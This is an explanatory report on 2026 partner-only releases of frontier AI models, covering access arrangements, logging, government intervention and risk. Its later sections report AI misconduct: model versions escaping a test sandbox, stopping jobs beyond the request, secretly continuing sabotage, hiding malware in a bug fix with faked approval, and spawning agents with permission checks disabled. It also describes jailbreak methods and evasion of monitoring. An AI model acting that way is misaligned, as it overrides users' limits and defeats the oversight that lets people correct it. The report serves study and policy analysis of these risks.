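# Safety obligations when frontier AI models are released only to private partners

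## What does it mean to release a frontier model only to private partners?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. (California's law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations.) A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build such models and normally sell access to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, which is called general availability. Since April 2026, developers have also released some of their most capable models, or less restricted versions of them, only to selected outside organisations. This partner-only release falls between public launch and use inside the company, and a safety rule that applies to one of those may or may not apply to it.

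Partners normally get access to the model without receiving a copy of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its refusals without the developer knowing, so the weights stay on servers. Partners send text (a prompt) and get text back (an output), usually through an API, the channel by which one program calls another. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a checklist from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, describes the advantage of hosted access as the provider's ability to restrict who uses the model and monitor what they do.

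Hosting also lets the developer add safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes several layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. While the model writes, classifiers (separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse) check the output, and in higher-risk cases the answer may pause while a larger reasoning model reads the conversation and decides whether the user may see it. Flagged activity can then lead to a review of the account across many conversations. With Claude Fable 5, a public model, a less capable model answers instead when classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch in June 2026.

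Developers record their risk decisions in system cards and frontier safety policies. A system card is the published report on one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In a frontier safety policy, a developer states in advance how it will assess and respond to severe risks. Under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the critical threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a later model, Astra, reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing and that OpenAI delayed its release.

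### Five forms of access

Short of an ordinary public launch, people reach a frontier model in one of five ways:

- Internal use: the developer's own staff and systems work with the model. Protein designers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.
- Evaluator access: an outside body tests the model or its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute probed Fable 5 and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests.
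- Temporary preview: selected customers get the model shortly before everyone else. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners in late June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, and opened it to the public on 9 July.
- Withheld model: partners use the model and the public cannot. Claude Mythos Preview went to the launch partners in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* and to over 40 other organisations.
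- Reduced-safeguard version: the public can use the model, and vetted partners get the same model with some safeguards off. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.2.

These are relations between a model and a user, so several can apply to the same model at once. In June 2026, Anthropic's own scientists were using the model behind Mythos 5, Glasswing partners were using it with its cyber safeguards lifted, and the public was using it under the name Fable 5.

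Reduced-safeguard versions usually come through a trusted-access programme, which vets organisations or people before giving them a model or setting unavailable to others. OpenAI runs one with different levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards, while verified defenders get more precise ones that allow most defensive security work. Since June 2026, individual members with access to the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger account security, because an attacker with a stolen login could bypass the vetting.

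Internal use differs from the other four in the model's safeguards and permissions, as well as in where it is used. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system is used for real work and not just tested. They point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs or writing to experimental code. A partner with a reduced-safeguard version comes closer to these conditions because it meets fewer refusals, but it takes no part in the developer's own research.

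### Who holds the weights, sees the logs and can cut off access

The temporary preview, the withheld model and the reduced-safeguard version all reach partners through the same channels. The answers for these three forms depend much more on the channel than on the form, so the table below groups the answers by channel.

| Access | Holds the weights | Sees the logs | Can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
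| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluator access | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, subject to the testing agreement | Developer |
| Partner, direct from the developer | Developer | Developer, or under newer schemes the customer | Developer |
| Partner, through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services runs a copy | Amazon Web Services | Amazon Web Services, and the developer by arrangement with it |
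| Partner, through Microsoft Foundry (Mythos models) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |

Developers need logs of prompts and outputs because some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Since 9 June 2026, the company has by default required logs for Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Its staff cannot ordinarily read what customers write. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof record.

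When partners reach a model through a cloud company, the developer, which knows the model best, may not see what they do with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through a platform called Bedrock. On 7 April it opened Claude Mythos Preview there to an allow-list of organisations, which its account teams contacted (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). The model runs in a deployment account inside AWS that the developer cannot enter, and the logs stay there too, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from the Fable models for up to 30 days, its own staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. Anthropic's notice, which extends to the whole Mythos class, likewise leaves data from Bedrock with AWS and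 data from Google's cloud with Google.

In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for storage and human review. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing under it. The company reading the logs changed within months, even though the model and the channel stayed the same.

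Microsoft's platform, Foundry, reverses this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service for all models, running some on Microsoft's machines and the rest, including Mythos, on Anthropic's own. Microsoft handles the sale and billing. Two partners could therefore use the same model through different cloud companies and have different firms monitoring them.

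A third arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems still scan the data, but the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing a similar system, which sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts behind it. Under Anthropic's published terms, some vetted security customers can keep their existing agreements that Anthropic stores nothing when they use Mythos 5.2, until Anthropic's scheme is ready. For those customers, classifiers can still judge each request as it arrives, but a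 pattern spread over many requests would be hard to find afterwards.

The host of a model can cut off access fastest, because every request passes through its servers. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its enquiries. Governments have also had some control over access. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the US government approved access "customer by customer", in the words of a memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that The Information obtained. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

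The chain can also extend beyond developer, cloud and partner. In August, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 inside its own security product and said that partners' cyber defence tools would also include it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A person at the end of such a chain uses a restricted model through another company's software and may never have dealt with the model's developer.

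### Earlier work on who should get access

Researchers were asking who should get what kind of access to AI models well before 2026. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should look beyond whether to publish AI software and let people use it at arm's length, mainly through cloud services, so that dangerous capabilities do not spread while safe ones remain usable. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with a trade-off between control and openness at each point. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged or gated access instead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this work and notes that all of it leaves developers to make the decisions about their own interfaces. It proposes instead that regulators run tiers of access based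 on the user's purpose.

Some current forms of private release appeared in this literature before developers adopted them at scale. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the temporary preview, a release that starts with a few selected deployers on a hosted service, where the developer can easily update or withdraw the model, and then widens in steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a design very close to the reduced-safeguard version. Users who pass a review get access to a separate, secured endpoint with a sensitive capability switched on, and everyone else gets the model without that capability.

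In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) criticized research for concentrating on public access and neglecting internal users, third parties and governments. They proposed describing any access decision by the group that gets access, the part of the model it can reach, and the style of access (sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying). Most partner-only releases are unusual in the group but fairly ordinary in the style. Partners sample outputs, as public customers do, but meet fewer refusals. Kembery and colleagues also warned that access that is too tight can concentrate power over AI in a few hands and delay safety research.

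Partnership on AI's guidance recommends that developers take on more safety duties as a model becomes more capable and as its release becomes wider. A frontier model released only to private partners ranks at the top for capability but near the bottom for breadth of release. Light duties will seem reasonable to someone who worries mainly about the number of possible attackers, but not to someone who worries about what one stolen account or careless partner could do with the strongest model available.

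### Four duties, and the events that start them

Four safety duties are relevant to partner-only release. Monitoring means watching how people use the model and how it behaves. Limits on use are the rules about who may do what with it. Incident reporting means telling an authority or another company when something goes wrong, and liability determines who pays for the harm. The arrangements described above affect all four. A developer that cannot see the logs has to rely on the cloud company or the partner to notice an incident, and a court deciding liability may find that the developer, the cloud company and the partner each controlled a different part of the system.

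Whether the law imposes any of these duties depends first on its trigger, the event that makes a duty begin. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it on its own code in February, gives it to twenty partners in April and never releases it to the public. A duty triggered by training applies from January, one triggered by internal use from February, and one triggered by supply to a third party from April. A duty triggered by public release never applies, however capable the model is and however long the partners use it. A single law can contain several triggers, so a developer may have to report on its internal risks long before it has any duties concerning its customers, or the reverse.

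One practical reason for late triggers is that anyone can see a public launch, whereas a regulator may have no way of knowing that a training run has finished. Kwon and Casper trace the preference for late triggers to older product regulation, which is based on the assumptions that development ends before deployment starts, danger comes from outside users, and obligations begin when a product enters the market. They write that outsiders normally learn of problems through user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these. Partner-only release probably produces some, since partners can notice faults and talk about them, but far fewer people see the model than after a public launch.

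Even a rule that clearly applies when a developer supplies a model to third parties leaves hard cases. Evaluators are third parties, but a legislator who wants more outside testing has a reason to exempt them. Cloud companies are also third parties, and they may hold a working copy of the model before any partner has sent a prompt. If a duty is instead tied to public release, partners with a temporary preview can use the model for a couple of weeks before the duty begins. For a version with reduced safeguards, the duty may already have begun because the public is using the same underlying model, but it is unclear whether the duty covers the whole model or only the version on general sale.

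## Which models have been released this way, and who decided?

Anthropic and OpenAI made at least seven partner-only releases between April and November 2026. Only one of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, never reached the public in any version. GPT-5.6 went to partners for 13 days and then to everyone. The other five were reduced-safeguard versions of models on general sale, so the most common question will be whether a duty covers a whole model or only one version of it.

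| Release | Date (2026) | Who got access | Form of access | Who decided | Did the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Withheld model | Anthropic, with the US government involved in the expansion | No |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Verified security professionals | Reduced-safeguard version | OpenAI | Only as standard GPT-5.4 |
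| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Reduced-safeguard version | OpenAI | Only as standard GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Reduced-safeguard version | Anthropic, then the US government from 12 to 30 June | Only as Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | Temporary preview | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Yes, on 9 July |
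| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 6 October | Vetted organisations | Reduced-safeguard version | Anthropic | Only as Fable 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted organisations | Reduced-safeguard version | Anthropic | Only as Fable 5.2 |

The two restrictions that the US government requested or imposed in June each ended within three weeks. The developers' own restrictions have lasted longer, but since June they have mostly determined which safeguards a customer gets, and the public has usually had some version of the same model.

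### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own staff were the first to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes early signs during training that it would be very capable. The company was worried enough about damage to its internal systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before giving staff wide access. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April.

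In its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Outside organisations were therefore probably working with a frontier model during part of February or March, before Anthropic had formally announced it.

Anthropic held the model back because the model was skilled at hacking. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic argued that the same skill would speed up attacks if anyone could buy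 access to the model. It also expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this choice, according to a footnote in the model's system card. Anthropic still judged the chance of catastrophe to be low for the risks assessed under that policy, including biological weapons and misaligned models. This was the first system card the company had published for a model it was not putting on general sale.

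Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, along with Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Another 40 or more organisations that maintain critical software brought the total to roughly 50. Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in usage credits. Google used its competitor's restricted model and also sold participants access to it through its cloud. Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to sell models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

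### How strong was the evidence?

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports the most useful outside test from the time of the launch. The institute had built a simulated company network in which a complete attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours or so. Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished three times. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in a separate set of hacking challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task.

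The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may understate what the model can do, since its performance was still improving when the testers reached their computing limit.

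Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit (a working method of taking advantage of the flaw), two skills that the launch claims about Mythos had conflated.

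Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring this skill, into one index, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide (a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), but GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received, and some had used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Epoch AI also notes that the partners' version completed a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The model had failed to complete that attack in the AI Security Institute's first evaluation.

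The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library already checked with other AI tools, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview.

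This supports Anthropic's reason for withholding the model better than it supports the claim that partners benefit. Attackers need working exploits, and the model improved most on earlier models at writing them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws before attackers do, and the model may have been only modestly better at that. Epoch AI does point out that exploit writing also helps defenders, because the model can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so people spend less time on false alarms.

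### OpenAI's cyber versions

OpenAI faced a similar problem but opened access to a much larger vetted group than Anthropic did. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes the model as a variant of the public GPT-5.4, trained further to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. Unlike the standard version, it could also analyse compiled software for weaknesses and malware. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme to thousands of verified professionals, compared with Anthropic's 50 or so organisations.

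OpenAI limited the preview of the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower group, defenders responsible for critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published on 7 May). The public had been using the standard GPT-5.5 for two weeks by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), security testing at the time suggested that even the standard model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs.

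Epoch AI's later analysis suggests that this comparison overstated GPT-5.5's relative ability. Still, the two companies' models were close enough in ability for many people to treat them as equals. Anthropic kept its whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold its model with standard safeguards and restricted only the more permissive version. No outside authority seems to have made either decision.

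### The government and the Glasswing expansion

The US government was interested in Mythos Preview from the beginning. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But by the end of the month, the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access, which would have brought the total to about 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. This account comes from press reports, one of which cites an anonymous official.

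Anthropic disputed the second objection. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing new participants with the government. About a month later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to around 150 new organisations, roughly twice as many as in the expansion the White House had reportedly opposed.

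Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had spent several weeks working with the US government, existing partners and the security industry before the expansion. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

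Anthropic thus chose to withhold the model, but by June it was no longer settling the size of the partner group alone.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June suspension

In the same post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough. In the launch post, Anthropic credited several months of improvements, and it later added that it had doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Neither fact fully explains why its view changed so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how short the restriction had been, since less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient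 for a model of this class.

Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on.

On Friday 12 June, three days after launch, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it also restricted internal use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off for all customers.

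The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method revealed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

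Vetted partners' version of Mythos 5 already had the cyber safeguards turned off, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself explain why they lost access. The partners' identities may have been part of the reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

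Mythos 5, the partner-only model, came back before Fable 5, the public one. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to allow more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use it too. The institutions were listed in an annex, and for the last few days of June this government list determined which outside organisations could use the model. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it had gone offline. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce".

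### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request and did not want this to become the normal process. It had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

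OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for a phased release, even though it had placed the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some parts of an exploit but did not produce a complete working one. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave that uncertainty and the size of the jump in capability as reasons.

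The preview ended with a public launch on 9 July, after further government testing. Accounts differ on whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reports.

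This may formally have been OpenAI's decision, but in practice it's fairer to call it a joint one. Two weeks earlier, the same government had issued an order that took a competitor's newest models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

Some releases are limited for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol in July on faster hardware from the chip company Cerebras, at first only to selected customers because capacity was short.

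### From a project to a standing programme

By autumn Anthropic had made the June arrangement routine. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, dates the public release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September and lists Mythos 5.1 as its counterpart for vetted organisations. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one, Specialized Access. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work.

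The tiers also cover Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two less powerful models that are easier to get, with fewer requests blocked. The tiers will include new models as Anthropic releases them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, kept the same split between public and vetted users.

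## What can still go wrong when only vetted organisations have access?

Limiting a model to vetted organisations mainly reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, because far fewer people can try to attack anyone with it. The developer also knows its customers, so it can trace a suspicious request to an account and hold partners to a stated purpose. According to Anthropic's system card, partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive cybersecurity. Restricting access also gives defenders the head start Anthropic wanted for them.

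Limiting access to vetted organisations does much less to prevent misuse by people who already have access than by outsiders, and very little to prevent harmful actions that the model takes without anyone asking for them.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and weaker safeguards

Developers vet organisations, and each organisation then chooses which employees use the model. An employee who wants to misuse it faces fewer obstacles than a public customer. Anthropic reports in its system card that the public Fable 5 performs only about as well on cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers its flagged requests. A partner's employee gets the full skill of Mythos 5. Intent is also hard to judge in cybersecurity, since a defender checking a flaw and an attacker planning to use it may send the same request.

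Anthropic's contractors are not partners, but they are relevant because Anthropic also trusted them with weaker safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rate and test its models for outside vendors worked without the filters that block help with biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, puts the total at about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is mildly reassuring about the contractors, whom only the vendors had vetted, but less so about Anthropic, which failed to notice for eleven months that a safeguard was missing.

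An attacker who steals a partner's login, or borrows one from a careless employee, skips the vetting. In April 2026 contractors obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, and rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. A stolen login from a security partner would be especially harmful, because the partner's conversations with the model may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

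Restricting access to a model can also weaken the testing of its remaining safeguards. Mythos Preview kept its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but few people could use the model. Anthropic therefore planned to base its bug bounty on generally available models instead. The bounty pays outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards.

### Harmful actions by the model inside a partner's systems

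Partners can use these models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. An agent with permission to run commands and change code can do damage even if everyone involved means well. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should pay more attention to this danger and less to misuse alone. They point to incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview. One version escaped a restricted test environment and then posted about its success on public websites. In another case, a user asked the model to stop one job and it also stopped others.

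Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, attributes all the severe incidents to versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. Some external pilot users also had those versions, so they were using the model when its behaviour was at its worst, although Anthropic does not describe any severe incident at a partner.

The AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. The model did not do so when given a fresh task. But when given transcripts in which an AI had already begun a sabotage attempt, it continued the attempt about twice as often as earlier models, usually in secret. The test was artificial, but an agent working inside a company reads a lot of text written by other people and programs, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili worry that attackers could plant the start of a sabotage attempt for it to continue.

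A later test of Mythos 5 was closer to the conditions partners have. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with the normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. rud.is counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, the agent tried to add malware to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval of the change.

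Vetted partners also use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and some may give it internet access. Such behaviour will probably be less common in ordinary defensive work than in a hacking challenge, and the institute may have removed more safeguards than partners can. But vetting partners does nothing to prevent this kind of incident.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* doesn't analyse partner use, because Anthropic reasoned that limited release had reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave it out. This seems right about the number of users but less convincing about the stakes, because Glasswing partners maintain the code behind operating systems, banks and cloud platforms. A weakness the model left in that code could matter as much as one in Anthropic's.

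### Internal use at the developer

Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, and it often works with little human interaction. It can use the company's computing resources but has no permission to manage access controls. A model with this much access could damage the research meant to keep it safe, or the training of its successors.

The threat model in the *Alignment Risk Update* is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic considers six pathways:

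- doing poor work on purpose across a lot of safety research
- sabotaging a few important safety experiments
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- poisoning the data that trains later models
- copying model weights to an outside server and running there
- keeping an unmonitored copy running on the company's own machines.

For harm to follow, the model must attempt one of these and succeed. Anthropic estimates the two parts separately.

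Anthropic has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would make no such attempts. Its staff found no sign of hidden goals that persist across situations. However, the model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past an obstacle, and in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Anthropic's alignment audit has known blind spots. In one exercise, the company trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring caught it.

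That monitoring is mostly retrospective. Other Claude models scan records of internal use and flag the worst cases, and researchers then review about 50 a week. The more thorough monitor, which covers prompts as well as outputs, samples 25% of actions from the most common agent tools and 0.2% of other internal tool-use traffic. A staff member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks, spent three weeks attacking the system, and the best strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic responds that Mythos Preview lacks information about these weaknesses and would be unlikely to find them unaided, but acknowledges that its protections depend significantly on this obscurity.

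Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors several chances. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then it is only about 37% when *n* is large. The other 63% is made up of a 37% chance of no attack and only a 26% chance of two or more. At this rate, a model that has attacked once therefore has about a 42% chance of attacking again. That chance is lower for a model that attacks more rarely and higher for one that attacks more often. Anthropic adds that a model would struggle to choose the rate so precisely, which is plausible, but the calculation supports its argument less than it first appears to.

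Anthropic rated every one of its mitigating factors as weak or moderate. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", an estimate that depends on several imperfect protections working together. It also admitted errors that it would not accept with more capable models. For example, in about 8% of training episodes the scoring system had access to the model's private reasoning, which may have taught the model to control what it writes there.

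In August, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The August report also describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs but has no record to check.

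For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it robust against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

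### Three gaps in oversight

Regulators may have difficulty seeing any of this. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how the measures treat internal use. Partner access avoids some of the difficulty.

One gap is that many rules don't clearly cover internal use. They exempt research or start at deployment, but a model that writes a company's code while helping to develop its successor is used for both research and operations. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. It is much clearer when a developer has supplied a model to a partner, because there is a date, a recipient and usually a contract.

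Another gap is that a model can change between scheduled checks. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily, with new training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, no new disclosure is due until the next scheduled report. Customers of a commercial product usually need it to stay stable, which limits this problem for partners but doesn't remove it. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training after seeing problems in early internal use, at a time when some outside pilot users also had early versions. Partners can also connect a model to new tools of their own, which changes what it can do without changing the model, and the developer may not know.

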